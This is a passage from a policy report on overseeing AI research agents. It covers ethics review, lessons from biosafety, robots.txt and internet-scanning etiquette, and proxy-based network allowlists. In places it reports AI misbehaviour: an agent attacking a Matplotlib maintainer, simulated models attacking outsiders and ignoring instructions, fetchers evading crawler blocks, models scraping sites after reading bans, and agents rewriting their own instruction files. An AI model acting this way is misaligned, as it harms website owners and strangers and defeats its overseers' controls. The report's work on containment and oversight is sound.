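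These are good results for a new review process, but the survey was small and the respondents had reason to be polite about a process that controlled their funding. It also didn't measure whether the process benefited anyone outside Stanford. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the inclusion of diverse stakeholders, possible misuse and unrepresentative data, which all concern what a technology might do once it exists. A panel reviewing agents would also need to ask about practical details, such as how many emails the agent can send in an hour.

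Making the review a condition of a grant means nobody has to argue about the definition of a human subject, and a foundation could impose the same condition on a nonprofit or startup it funds. The weakness is that most applicants haven't yet chosen their software or decided which sites the agent will visit. A panel can get them to commit to keeping a person in charge of outgoing messages, but somebody has to check a year later that they did.

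### Delay and cost

An IRB can take longer to approve a project than an agent takes to carry it out. In a study published in 2015, Hall and colleagues tracked 103 new proposals at one Veterans Affairs medical centre. The median time to approval was about four months for full review and just under three months for exempt and expedited projects. The NAACL chairs also mention waits of up to several months. Explore Science's system could complete about 120 studies one after another in 85 days, not counting the time for data collection.

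These waits are longer than most agent projects would face. The proposals at the medical centre dated from 2009 to 2011, and many involved patients. Investigators who were slow to respond to requests for changes caused 80% of the extreme delays. A campus office may settle a simple question about an exemption in days. Even so, a small lab can't always predict whether its review will be quick or slow, and a student with a three-month project doesn't have time to wait and find out.

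The cost falls mainly on institutions. In a 2005 paper, Sugarman and colleagues reported on a survey of 63 US academic medical centres, where running an IRB cost a median of about $740,000 a year, ranging from roughly $170,000 to $4.7 million. Prices have risen since then, and a medical school's board does far more than an agent project would need, but the figures still make it unrealistic for each small nonprofit to set up its own board. If universities sent every agent project to existing boards, they would have to hire more staff or delay clinical trials.

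### Technical skill and spreading paperwork

Many IRB members know little about how agents work. Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, told Relias Media that researchers and board members alike may not know the right questions to ask about an AI tool. The IEEE committee says some standard computer security concerns, such as how to disclose a flaw responsibly, may be completely unfamiliar to board members. A board might review a consent form closely without asking whether the agent can open a new email account.

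The Common Rule already offers a partial answer by letting a board invite outside experts to advise it, though they can't vote. Jackson suggests recruiting computer scientists from the same campus. One engineer with a list of questions could probably find the worst problems in an agent's set-up in an afternoon. But few engineers have the time, and on a small campus the ones who know most about agents may be the people whose project needs review.

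Ethics reviews also tend to involve more forms and offices over time. UC Irvine's *Artificial Intelligence + Human Research* (2024) sends researchers who want an AI tool outside the university's existing contracts to the procurement office. If the study uses identifiable information, or the AI makes decisions that affect participants, they must also work with campus lawyers, a privacy office and information security. Studies that use health data involve another committee. NC State requires a security assessment for every AI tool, however harmless the data. Each step has a reason, but most protect the university or the participants' data, so a project could satisfy all these offices and still let its agent pester strangers.

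Heavy paperwork can also make oversight worse. If students must fill in the same twenty pages whether an agent will read public papers or email 500 people, they may be tempted to run it from a personal laptop and tell nobody. Requiring review only when an agent can contact people or change something outside the lab would give fewer students a reason to hide their projects.

### Standing protocols and independent boards

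A standing protocol is an approval for a class of similar projects, so a committee doesn't have to examine each one. For research agents, it might specify the tools an agent may use, whom it may contact, how many messages it may send and who reads them before they are sent. A lab could then start a new project within those limits on the same day. It would return to the committee only to change the limits, and the Common Rule already lets a single reviewer approve minor changes to approved research.

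Bellberry's approval worked in much this way. It fixed the tests, the recruitment and the consent process, and the agent produced three different studies within those limits. The approach suits agents because a committee can list their permissions beforehand but not their exact steps. But it depends on software that enforces the limits. If a protocol allows ten emails a day and the agent has an unrestricted mail account, the committee is relying on the agent to keep to the limit.

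Independent boards, which review other institutions' research for a fee, could help organisations that have no committee. The Common Rule also allows a university to rely on one under a written agreement. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that independent boards had reviewed about half of investigational drug research in 2021, up from a quarter in 2012. A fee of a few thousand dollars would be tolerable for a startup that is already paying participants, but wildly out of proportion for a literature review that costs $114 to run.

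A board that depends on fees also has a reason to please its customers. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office disclosed that it had invented a medical device company and sent a fake surgical study to independent boards. Coast IRB approved it, and two others rejected it. University boards can be careless too, as Minnesota's brief review of the Linux patches suggests. But a startup can choose its board, so anyone who accepts an independent board's approval as evidence should know how often that board rejects studies.

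### Operators whom no committee reaches

A hobbyist has no institution, usually no grant and no plan to publish, so neither an IRB nor a funder's panel can require them to submit to review. The anonymous operator whose agent attacked a Matplotlib maintainer called the project a "social experiment", and no committee had reason to know it existed. Many startups are in the same position. They can avoid the Common Rule by not taking federal money, and they may describe an experiment on strangers as product testing.

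The government could extend the rule a little without a new law. Heads of federal departments may require research they support or regulate to follow some or all of it, even if the work has no human subjects. An agency could require its grantees to consider bystanders whenever an AI agent has write access. That would cover many university groups and some startups, but not hobbyists.

Phoebe Friesen, a bioethicist at McGill University, and colleagues told Relias Media that review of health research involving AI should depend on risk and uncertainty, not on whether a project meets the definition of research. Regulators would have to make that change, because individual boards can't. For agents, reviewers would look first at what the software can do to other people, much as biosafety committees look at the organism and the planned procedures, and they would treat the two identical emails to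 a maintainer alike.

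## Which parts of biosafety practice carry over to research agents?

Small operators can use biosafety practice to grade projects, but it is less useful for containing them. A biosafety committee decides how strict a laboratory must be based on both the organism and the planned procedure, and a reviewer could similarly assess an AI model together with its online access. Containment is harder to carry over because laboratory organisms can be kept inside, whereas a research agent often has to reach the outside world to do its job.

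### Organisms, procedures and rooms

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2024) guidelines for genetic research sort organisms into four risk groups, based on how ill they make healthy adults and whether the disease can be prevented or treated. Group 1 organisms don't cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and often preventable or treatable. Organisms in groups 3 and 4 cause serious or lethal disease. A treatment or vaccine may exist for group 3, but usually doesn't for group 4.

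Biosafety levels describe the laboratory, and each level adds safeguards to those of the level below. The examples for the first three levels in this table come from Lab Manager's *What Are Biosafety Levels?*.

| Biosafety level | Example | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary good practice: gloves, handwashing, no food at the bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella*, HIV | Specially trained staff, restricted access, ventilated cabinets for work that could splash or create a mist |
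| 3 | Tuberculosis, yellow fever | All open work in cabinets, two sets of doors, air that flows inward |
| 4 | Ebola | Suits with their own air supply or fully sealed cabinets, in an isolated part of the building |

An organism's risk group and a lab's biosafety level often have the same number, so people confuse them. Lab Manager calls "We work with a Level 3 organism" a category error, and usually a sign that somebody has skipped the risk assessment.

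That assessment starts with the organism's risk group and then considers what the researchers will do with it. Dengue virus is in group 2, and a laboratory can grow it at level 2, but NIH recommends stricter containment for infecting animals with it. Blood samples containing HIV also belong at level 2. Staff who concentrate the virus use level 3 practices in a level 2 room, and industrial-scale production needs a level 3 laboratory. Genetic changes can also raise or lower the level an experiment needs. NIH acknowledges that the assessment is "ultimately a subjective process". The standard US laboratory manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is only advisory and states that no single document could list every combination of risk and precaution.

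### Approval, notice and exemption

The NIH Guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and similar molecules, meaning genetic material that researchers have joined together or made artificially. They date from the 1970s, after biologists had voluntarily paused some of this work to decide how to do it safely. How much review an experiment needs depends on its category:

- The riskiest experiments need approval from both NIH and a local committee before they start. One of the examples that MTSU (2026), a university in Tennessee, gives its researchers is making a microbe resistant to a drug when it isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally.
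- Many others need only the local committee's approval, such as testing engineered microbes on animals at level 2 or above.
- For some low-risk work, researchers notify the committee when they begin. UC San Diego's *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* calls this "registration simultaneous with initiation". Creating a new strain of genetically altered mice at level 1 is a typical case.
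- The rest is exempt. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, gives the purchase of such mice as an example.

The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) advises researchers who can't tell which category applies to their experiment to register it anyway.

Local oversight is the job of the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which has at least five members. Two of them must have no other connection with the institution and represent the surrounding community. The IBC checks the researcher's risk assessment, the facilities and the staff's training, and sets the biosafety level. It is a better model than an IRB for protecting the third parties whom agents affect, because an IRB weighs the risks to research subjects, while an IBC also has to consider neighbours who have nothing to do with the experiment.

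NIH enforces its Guidelines through funding. An institution that receives any NIH support for this kind of research must apply the Guidelines to all such research on its premises, whoever pays for it. If one laboratory breaks them, NIH can suspend funds for other laboratories at the same institution, so administrators and colleagues have a reason to care whether other laboratories comply. A funder of AI research could set the same condition for every agent with write access at a university, including those that no grant pays for. The condition would not cover a startup that has never applied for a grant.

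### The reforms of 2026

NIH wants to replace the Guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on 19 August, contains a draft policy for laboratory work with all hazards to human health, including both natural and engineered pathogens. Comments closed on 19 October. In slides from June, NIH (2026) said it planned to publish the final policy in the autumn, to take effect six months later.

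The draft rules would make routine work easier to approve. Committees can't currently delegate reviews, but under the draft, one member could approve listed types of low-risk research, such as work with well-understood cell lines (NIH, 2026). Approvals would last up to three years, but researchers would have to return to the committee before making any change that could affect the original risk assessment. If an organism is new and has no recommended containment level, the committee would have to wait for NIH to set one.

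On 20 July, the United States Government (2026) stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which could have serious consequences for society and makes an organism more harmful in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist a vaccine. An independent body will review borderline projects, normally within 90 days. Federally funded work that might meet the definition is suspended until the review system exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion.

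The White House policy on high-risk life sciences research doesn't ban purely computational work, such as an agent designing organisms, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a group of federal agencies will instead monitor the use of AI in biology. The ban can apply once somebody proposes to make what the agent designed.

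### How well biosafety rules work

The number of accidents these rules prevent is hard to estimate, because nobody has a full count of accidents or of the laboratories where they could happen. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office found that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. A 2023 review by Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found reports of just over 300 people worldwide who caught infections in laboratories between 2000 and 2021. That is a small number for 22 years, but it includes only reported cases.

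Institutions sometimes hide accidents even when the law requires a report. In 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory. The university told the federal authorities only in 2007, after an activist group had asked for its records, and later paid a $1 million penalty. Concealing the infection was probably easier than explaining it, and operators whose agents misbehave will often be tempted to hide it for the same reason.

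In its draft, NIH tries to change this partly by requiring institutions to post incident reports online. People outside now have to request them under freedom-of-information law. The draft would also set up a centre for confidential reports of near misses. NIH promises not to punish institutions for what they report, unless an infection or a release into the environment resulted. The trade publication Tradeline quotes an official at a university where staff have reported near misses without fear of punishment for at least a decade. The official thinks this has likely prevented accidents, though an opinion from the person in charge is not strong evidence.

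Privately funded research is the larger gap in oversight. In a footnote to the July policy, the government acknowledges that it would need a new statute to stop dangerous gain-of-function research by every US organisation. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and calls on Congress to fix it. Federal law does control a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, whoever holds them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has also applied the NIH Guidelines to private companies through a city ordinance since 1977, and it still became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Such local rules suit laboratories, which can't easily move, but an agent's operator can rent a server in another country within minutes.

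### Jordan's review committee for AI

In 2019, Sara Jordan, then at Virginia Tech, proposed that universities create AI research review committees. She thought biosafety committees were the best existing model. Each AI committee would have at least seven members, including someone from outside the institution and, as AI systems became more capable, someone to speak on the systems' behalf. A federal committee would review the riskiest projects.

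Jordan also adapted the four risk groups. Group 1 includes games that adjust themselves to the player. Group 2 includes autocorrect, which may weaken people's spelling, and diagnostic software that may weaken doctors' skills. Group 3 is for systems that could significantly interfere with people's decisions or sense of self, and group 4 is for those that could do so irreparably, such as a superintelligence that copies itself beyond human control. Her parallel list for autonomous machines ranges from robot vacuum cleaners to humanoid robots.

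Jordan used these groups and the research setting to decide how much review a project needs. Classroom demonstrations on systems without a network connection are exempt. Taking an existing low-risk system apart to see how it works requires notice. A prototype in group 2 needs the committee's approval, and the federal committee advises on systems in group 3 that can copy or correct themselves on a poorly controlled network. The application form includes questions about network access and security.

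The network exemption is the most useful part for research agents, because anyone can check whether a machine is online. The risk groups are much less useful. They mostly grade how a system affects the people who use it, and an agent that sends false claims to charities hardly affects its user. Jordan was writing before language models could run email accounts, and a committee that used her groups today might well approve the agents in the AI Village. Another exemption covers buying commercial AI to study its characteristics, which is roughly what Sage was doing there.

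In 2023, Anthropic borrowed from biosafety more directly for its AI Safety Levels, which require stronger security and safeguards as the company's models become more dangerous. The levels apply to the model and bind its developer. They cover only the half of the assessment that corresponds to the organism, because they don't distinguish between a customer whose agent reads papers and one whose agent emails strangers.

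### What carries over

The biosafety practice that carries over best is grading hazard and procedure together. In the soil-sensor project, the same model could summarise stored papers in a sandbox or write to their authors from the student's account. Summarising the papers deserves about as much attention as work with harmless *E. coli*, but somebody needs to read each message before it is sent, even though the model's capabilities are the same in both tasks.

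Standing approvals also transfer well, much like the standing protocols an ethics committee could issue. Notice at the start would suit agents that read public pages at a modest rate. The lab would send a short description on the day it begins and would not have to wait for an answer. Such a system depends on researchers grading their own work honestly. Under the July policy on pathogens, researchers must state in writing whether their project might be dangerous, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A university could apply the same sensible check to a handful of agent projects for very little money.

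Biosafety training prepares staff for spills as well as normal work. Training for agent operators could be shorter, perhaps an hour on how to stop the agent, revoke its passwords, save its records and contact the people it has affected. A practice run would be the most important part, because a student who has never tried to stop an agent may take much longer than the hour AISI needed to shut everything down after its first alert.

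Laboratories also name a person responsible for biosafety. Under NIH's draft, an institution with level 3 or level 4 laboratories must appoint a biological safety officer, who inspects those laboratories and investigates incidents. Other institutions can give these duties to an official who has another job. A four-person lab could likewise make one of its members responsible for its research agents, provided that person has the authority to stop a colleague's agent and can be reached while it runs.

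### Where the comparison fails

Dangerous organisms are harder to obtain than software and easier to count. A laboratory can lock a virus in a freezer and record who opens the freezer. Restricting who may hold a downloadable model would achieve little, because nobody can tell how many copies exist. A campus can still control what an agent uses to affect others, such as university accounts and outgoing connections.

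A model's hazard can also change suddenly when the provider releases a new version. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often than the later Mythos 5.1. A committee that had approved "the provider's latest model" would have approved both. NIH's rule that researchers must seek approval for significant changes would cover this in principle, but a committee that meets once a month can't keep up with new releases. More realistically, the lab could fix the model's version where the provider allows it and repeat a short test before switching.

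AI models have no agreed hazard classification. Biosafety's risk groups rest on decades of medical evidence about particular organisms, such as how many particles cause an infection and whether a vaccine works. AISI's simulations are starting to provide comparable evidence for AI models, but only about hacking. Under NIH's draft, an unlisted organism doesn't automatically belong in group 1, and NIH suggests that work with gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population) might begin under stricter containment until evidence justifies relaxing it. An operator could likewise give an unfamiliar model read access and a few supervised tasks before letting it send anything.

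The most serious mismatch is that many agents need internet access. Containment can be uncomfortable and expensive for researchers studying a virus, but it rarely prevents the experiment, because they can do the work inside a biosafety cabinet. An agent that has to find last week's papers can't do so from a sealed sandbox. Its work is more like a field trial, in which researchers deliberately release an organism outdoors. NIH's draft doesn't cover such releases, and other agencies, including the Department of Agriculture, regulate many of them.

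A field trial still has boundaries. NIH mentions studying an organism in an isolated place, in a climate where it can't survive, or where it has no wild relatives to breed with. The Northeastern researchers similarly recruited colleagues as targets, although their agents could still reach outsiders. An operator can limit whom an agent can contact even when sealing it off isn't possible.

Online research can also move faster than laboratory work. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect physical experiments to remain slow and expensive even as AI makes new hypotheses almost free. The slow pace of experiments gives a biosafety committee time to meet. An agent that works entirely online can start a project and contact a hundred people in one afternoon.

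Finally, biologists have a personal reason to be careful, since the person at the bench is usually the first to get infected. An operator whose agent floods a small archive with requests may not notice. Oversight of agents therefore can't rely as much on the operator's self-interest and has to give more weight to outside complaints.

### Community laboratories and hobbyists

Amateur biologists are the closest precedent for hobbyists who run agents. Since about 2010, many have worked in community laboratories such as Genspace in New York, where members share equipment and work at biosafety level 1. In 2011, groups in Europe and North America wrote short codes of ethics, under which amateurs should work safely, share what they do and use biology only for peaceful purposes. NIH's current rules don't apply to a community laboratory that has no NIH funding or sponsor, and the draft only encourages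 such groups to follow its principles.

The codes have no penalties, so most practical control comes from the shared lab. Newcomers must complete safety training to get access, other members can see what is on the bench, and the managers can refuse to order a hazardous organism. Amateurs accept this because a laboratory is expensive to build at home. In a 2013 survey by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, only 8% of amateur biologists worked exclusively at home. These arrangements seem to have worked reasonably well, but the organisms were mostly harmless and nobody has kept a reliable record of accidents.

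Hobbyists who run agents have much less reason to join a club, because all they need is a home computer and a credit card. A club could still attract some of them by offering shared computing power, a tested sandbox and someone to ask for help. MJ Rathbun's operator, who wanted to remain anonymous, would probably not have joined.

A code of conduct would reach more people if it came with the software. OpenClaw's developers could put default instructions in each agent's SOUL.md file to identify the operator, leave strangers alone and stop when someone objects. The user or the agent could delete these instructions, and a model may ignore them, as Mythos 5 sometimes did in AISI's simulation, so the program would also need a setting that blocks outgoing messages until the user allows them.

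## What can the customs of web crawling and internet measurement teach?

Anyone can follow the customs of web crawling and internet measurement, with or without an institution. Crawlers respect the wishes that website owners state in a robots.txt file, and researchers who scan the network identify themselves and stop scanning anyone who asks them to. These habits take little effort and would prevent much of the nuisance that agents cause by reading websites. They help much less with agents that post and send messages.

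### How robots.txt works

In 1994 the webmaster Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt after crawlers (programs that follow links from page to page) overwhelmed his site. Search engines adopted the idea, and it remained an informal custom until 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version, *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues.

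The file is plain text at a fixed address on the site. A small museum's might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /catalogue/
Allow: /catalogue/help.html
Crawl-delay: 10

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

- The first line opens a group of rules for every crawler that the file doesn't name elsewhere.
- The "Disallow" line asks those crawlers not to fetch any address that starts with /catalogue/.
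- The "Allow" line makes an exception for one help page. When two rules conflict, a crawler should follow the longer match.
- "Crawl-delay" asks for ten seconds between requests. RFC 9309 doesn't define this line, though many sites use it.
- The last two lines ask ExampleBot to stay away from the whole site.

If a robots.txt file has a group of rules for a named crawler, that crawler follows only those rules. If the museum's rules for ExampleBot had covered only the images, the bot could have ignored the request about the catalogue. Crawlers may fetch anything from a site that has no robots.txt file, but if a server error makes the file unreachable, they must treat the whole site as off limits.

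That "must" applies only to people who choose to follow the standard. Koster and his co-authors write that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". A robots.txt file therefore neither grants nor denies legal access. An owner who wants to keep a page private needs a password, since naming the page in robots.txt only shows everyone where it is.

The rules can also specify only which addresses a crawler may fetch, not whether it may log in, post or send messages. An agent could follow every rule in the file and still submit the museum's contact form 500 times.

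RFC 9309 also does not cover what happens to a page after a crawler fetches it. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences to fill this gap. Its drafts define a vocabulary for uses such as training AI models, and a way for site owners to state their preferences in robots.txt or alongside each page. The group missed its first deadline, in August 2025, partly because its members disagreed about which uses to list. Compliance with a finished standard would still be voluntary, and the standard would still not cover posting or sending messages.

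### Crawler or browser?

An AI agent that opens a page to answer someone's question is an automated program, like a crawler, but it also does what that person's browser would have done. AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to such agents. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) compares their stated positions. OpenAI argues that the rules "may not apply" to its ChatGPT-User fetcher because a human starts each request. Anthropic says its bots respect robots.txt and makes no exception for user-initiated requests. xAI's documentation doesn't address the question.

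Perplexity's conduct has been more contentious. *terms.txt* (2026) cites an August 2025 report by Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. The report found that when sites refused Perplexity's official crawler, Perplexity still opened their pages by using other names and switching between networks.

Both comparisons fit some research agents. When a student asks about one paper and reads the answer, the agent is much like a browser. When it opens 300 pages overnight for a literature review, it loads them faster than the student ever would, and the websites have to serve them all. Operators should treat such an agent as a crawler, whatever their provider's policy is. They lose little by doing so, because the agent can list the pages it skipped and the student can open the important ones by hand.

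### How well crawlers and agents comply

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues analysed about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at Duke University over 40 days. On one busy site, they tried three increasingly strict robots.txt files for two weeks each. They identified 130 bots by name and found that compliance fell as the rules got stricter. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. AI assistants and collectors of training data complied less than search-marketing bots but more than ordinary search engines. Some of the apparent violations came from impostors using a well-behaved bot's name. The data came from a single university and are of little use for studying agents that pose as ordinary browsers.

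Chen and colleagues tested AI search services between September and November 2026 by asking them about pages on two sites the researchers controlled. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, while OpenAI's never requested it. xAI's fetcher identified itself as Safari or Chrome, and the researchers saw no robots.txt request they could attribute to it. It sent a median of six requests per question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks in all. Both test sites allowed all crawlers, so the study could not show whether Anthropic's fetcher would have complied if robots.txt had disallowed it.

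An overloaded server can also send a Retry-After message giving the number of seconds to wait. When Chen and colleagues requested a ten-second wait, none of the three fetchers waited that long and then retried. Anthropic's did not retry, which spared the server further load. OpenAI's retried too soon after one type of error, and xAI's sent its usual overlapping requests.

An operator who relies on a provider's built-in search can't change any of this. The three providers reuse fetched pages for other customers, which reduces traffic but can give a researcher an old version. In a test on 90 homepages that change often, 65% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than an hour old.

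Operators who write their own fetching program have more control, but they shouldn't rely on the model to follow a site's rules. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) asked six models to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites whose terms or robots.txt prohibit scraping. When the prompt didn't mention any rules, five of the models hardly ever declined, and Grok 4.2 declined 11% of the time. Giving the models links to the rules made little difference. GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms 83% of the time, but declined to scrape only 14% of the sites. Compliance rose above 70% for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when the prompt included the full text of the rules.

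Most of these sites, 1,024 of the 1,626, prohibited scraping only in their terms. A model that obeyed robots.txt perfectly but ignored the terms would have complied on 37% of the sites. Most of the models had compliance rates near zero, so they ignored nearly all the robots.txt bans as well, although some of those bans named only particular companies' crawlers. The results show that a model can read a rule and then break it, though loading one landing page does almost no harm and newer models have since replaced these. A fetching program can check robots.txt itself and refuse prohibited requests, so that obeying the file doesn't depend on the model.

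Imperial and colleagues also gave 180 people a similar task. Those who received no reminder about the rules declined to scrape 49% of the prohibited sites, but also 39% of the permitted ones. They were more cautious than the models but not much better at telling prohibited sites from permitted ones.

### How researchers scan the internet

Internet measurement researchers developed their own customs partly because ethics committees often don't review their work. *Guardians of DNS Integrity* (2024), for example, describes a scan that a university's IRB considered outside its scope because it involved no human subjects.

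The best-known customs come from the developers of ZMap, a free program released in 2013. It can contact nearly every address in the internet's older numbering system, about four billion of them, in under an hour. No one could ask all their owners for permission first. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Years of ZMap*, count more than 300 research papers that used the program, and recommend six practices:

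1. Check whether existing data would answer the question. If not, scan no more, no more often and no faster than the research requires.
2. Publish a website that describes the scans, and make it easy to find out from the scanning address who is responsible.
3. Offer a simple way to opt out, and list the addresses the scans come from so that owners can block them.
4. Run new code against your own systems first, then do small experiments before a full scan.
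5. Tell the local IT and security teams, who may receive complaints.
6. Report any security problems to people who can fix them.

Durumeric and colleagues call this a starting point for most research rather than a set of requirements, and warn against treating it as proof that a study was ethical. They have also learned to verify that an opt-out request comes from the network's real owner, and they let requests expire after one or two years because addresses change owners.

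The website of the non-profit measurement.network, for example, has an emergency phone number, an opt-out page, and a list of current measurements and the people running them.

### Do good manners reduce complaints?

The evidence is encouraging but weak. In their first year, ZMap's developers ran about 200 scans under an earlier version of these practices and heard from 145 recipients, 15 of whom were hostile. *Clusters in the Expanse* (2018) describes six months of clearly identified, rate-limited scans. Four people emailed, all to ask for more information. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015) reports 89 emails about another identified project. Sixteen were simple requests for exclusion, and most of the others came from curious administrators.

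None of these projects compared identified scans with anonymous ones, and they differed in size and method. Complaints are also a poor measure of harm. Publishing an email address makes it easier to complain, so a courteous project may well receive more complaints than a rude one.

That mail is useful in itself. *No Need for Black Chambers* reports that investigating one complaint uncovered a bug that made part of a mail server crash. Similarly, an operator whose agent is slowing down a stranger's database may not find out unless the stranger knows whom to write to.

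Many scanners ignore the customs. *Please Stop Knocking on My Door* (Kasama, Endo and colleagues, 2025) identified 46 organisations that scan the internet. Nearly 70% of the scanners that appeared to be doing surveys did not reveal who ran them. About half of the scanners with a known owner had no effective opt-out. A researcher interviewed for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) also complained that most scanners leave no proper contact details.

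### The case for letting agents in

Crawling customs mostly concern what visitors owe to websites. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that websites also have duties towards people who use agents. They propose three principles:

- Delegation: anyone entitled to use a site should normally be able to send an authenticated agent instead, just as they can choose their own browser.
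- Transparency on both sides: sites should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. Where a person could visit anonymously, the agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it.
- Proportional restriction: a site should restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, by the least restrictive means that works, and at a cost that doesn't outweigh the benefit.

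Limiting server load, preventing fraud, protecting other people's privacy and preserving a forum meant for humans would all be valid reasons to restrict agents, but protecting a company from competitors would not.

Website owners object that they pay for the servers and should decide who uses them. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question can cause 20 times as much traffic as a human visitor. Agents also don't look at advertisements, which pay for many sites. They can create work for volunteers too. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia articles, and volunteers had to identify and ban it. Volunteers can manage one such agent, but hundreds could overwhelm the people who review changes.

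Pattison and colleagues accept the ban on TomWikiAssist and would let sites limit traffic that causes real costs. They are less sympathetic to sites that lose advertising revenue, since people may already use ad blockers. They expect publishers to earn money from licences and small payments by agents.

Pattison and colleagues' argument works best against large platforms, which can measure a risk and set up separate access for agents. A teacher who runs a chemistry wiki can do neither. Pattison and colleagues would accept safety tests as evidence of a risk, so a site wouldn't have to wait for an outage, but the teacher is unlikely to have any test results. Small sites should be free to block agents without justifying it.

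Delegation also gives research agents less freedom than it might seem to, because it limits an agent to what its user could do. A student with library access, for example, may read journal articles but usually may not download 5,000 of them in a night.

### Why the customs lasted, and what strains them

Robots.txt lasted for decades because both search engines and site owners benefited. Search engines sent visitors to the sites they crawled, so owners wanted most of their pages included. The main search engines were few and well known, and they came back constantly, so one that ignored an owner's wishes risked losing access. Owners could also spot most other bots by their speed or the software they used.

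AI services have weakened this exchange. *terms.txt* cites figures showing that people who saw a Google AI summary clicked on one of its sources in only 1% of visits. The site still pays to serve the page but rarely gains a reader. In response, many owners have used robots.txt to refuse AI companies. *terms.txt* argues that a file meant for stating preferences can't function as a licensing system.

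The number of visitors with no reputation to protect has also grown. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites data showing that crawling triggered by users' requests increased more than fifteenfold during 2025. A hobbyist whose agent visits a site once loses little if the owner blocks it, and an agent that controls an ordinary browser is hard to recognise. One large network now blocks by default any bot it classifies as an agent from pages with advertisements on new sites.

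A site that blocks every agent that identifies itself puts honest operators at a disadvantage, because it shuts out a student's properly labelled agent but lets in one posing as Safari. Signed agent identities might eventually let sites admit the agents they trust. Until then, honest operators will lose access to some pages, and should ask the owner for access or find another copy instead of disguising the agent.

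### What an operator can do in an afternoon

For an agent that reads public pages, these customs come down to eight courtesies:

1. Look for an existing dataset, a bulk download or an official interface for programs before sending the agent to a site's pages.
2. Give the agent a name, and include it in the identification line of every request along with the address of a project page.
3. On that page, say who runs the agent, what it is for and when it will finish. Add an email address that somebody checks every day while the agent is running.
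4. Make the fetching program check robots.txt and refuse disallowed pages without consulting the model.
5. Send one request at a time to each site, with a pause of at least ten seconds. Wait longer if the site asks, and don't retry missing or forbidden pages.
6. Test the agent on your own site, then on three or four others, and read the logs before going further.
7. If an owner objects, block that site in the program the same day.
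8. Tell the campus IT team, or whoever manages the network, what the agent will be doing.

A ten-second pause between requests limits the agent to 360 requests an hour on any one site. ZMap's documentation advises going more slowly when the target is small, and the agent should likewise pause longer on a village archive's site than on a national library's. Handling the contact mailbox shouldn't take much time. On a mailing list for network operators, a contributor called randy wrote that a research network that actively probes others gets a message or two a month.

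An operator who uses a provider's search tool can't set the pause between requests or the name they carry, but can choose a provider that reads robots.txt. These courtesies don't replace ethics review when a project studies people. *Safe Internet Measurement* (Learmonth, 2025) makes the same point about similar guidelines for measurement.

These customs are also not enough for an agent that writes to people. Opting out works for scans because the first contact barely burdens the recipient. A ZMap probe is a few dozen bytes, and usually no human sees it. An unwanted email takes up someone's time before they can opt out. If Rob Pike had been able to opt out of the AI Village's messages, he would still have received the first thank-you note. Before an agent posts, edits or sends anything, its operator needs the recipient's agreement or, failing that, a person who reads each message and decides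 whether it is worth sending.

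## What do network limits and approval steps achieve, and what do they cost a small lab?

Network limits can prevent harm even when an agent ignores its instructions, so they are more dependable than instructions alone. A small lab can set up the most useful ones in a day or two, though they need some upkeep. Approval steps usually go with them, but people soon stop reading the requests if an agent sends too many.

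### Limits on where an agent can connect

The safest starting point is to block every outside address except the few the work requires. NemoClaw, a sandbox for OpenClaw agents, works this way. According to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent*, each of its rules specifies a destination, the program that may connect to it, the type of request and the part of the site. An operator who lists forbidden sites instead has to guess where an agent might go, and OpenAI probably would not have thought to list a teacher's chemistry wiki.

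The agent must not be able to edit the allowlist. OpenClaw agents can rewrite their own instruction files, so a list in the same folder would offer little protection. The usual solution is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that serves as the agent's only connection to the internet. The proxy checks each request against the list, then forwards or refuses it.

A proxy can also log the time, destination and size of every request. If an archive complains that its server went down overnight, the operator can check whether the agent was responsible. The log belongs outside the sandbox too. Somebody has to read it, because a log doesn't stop anything by itself.

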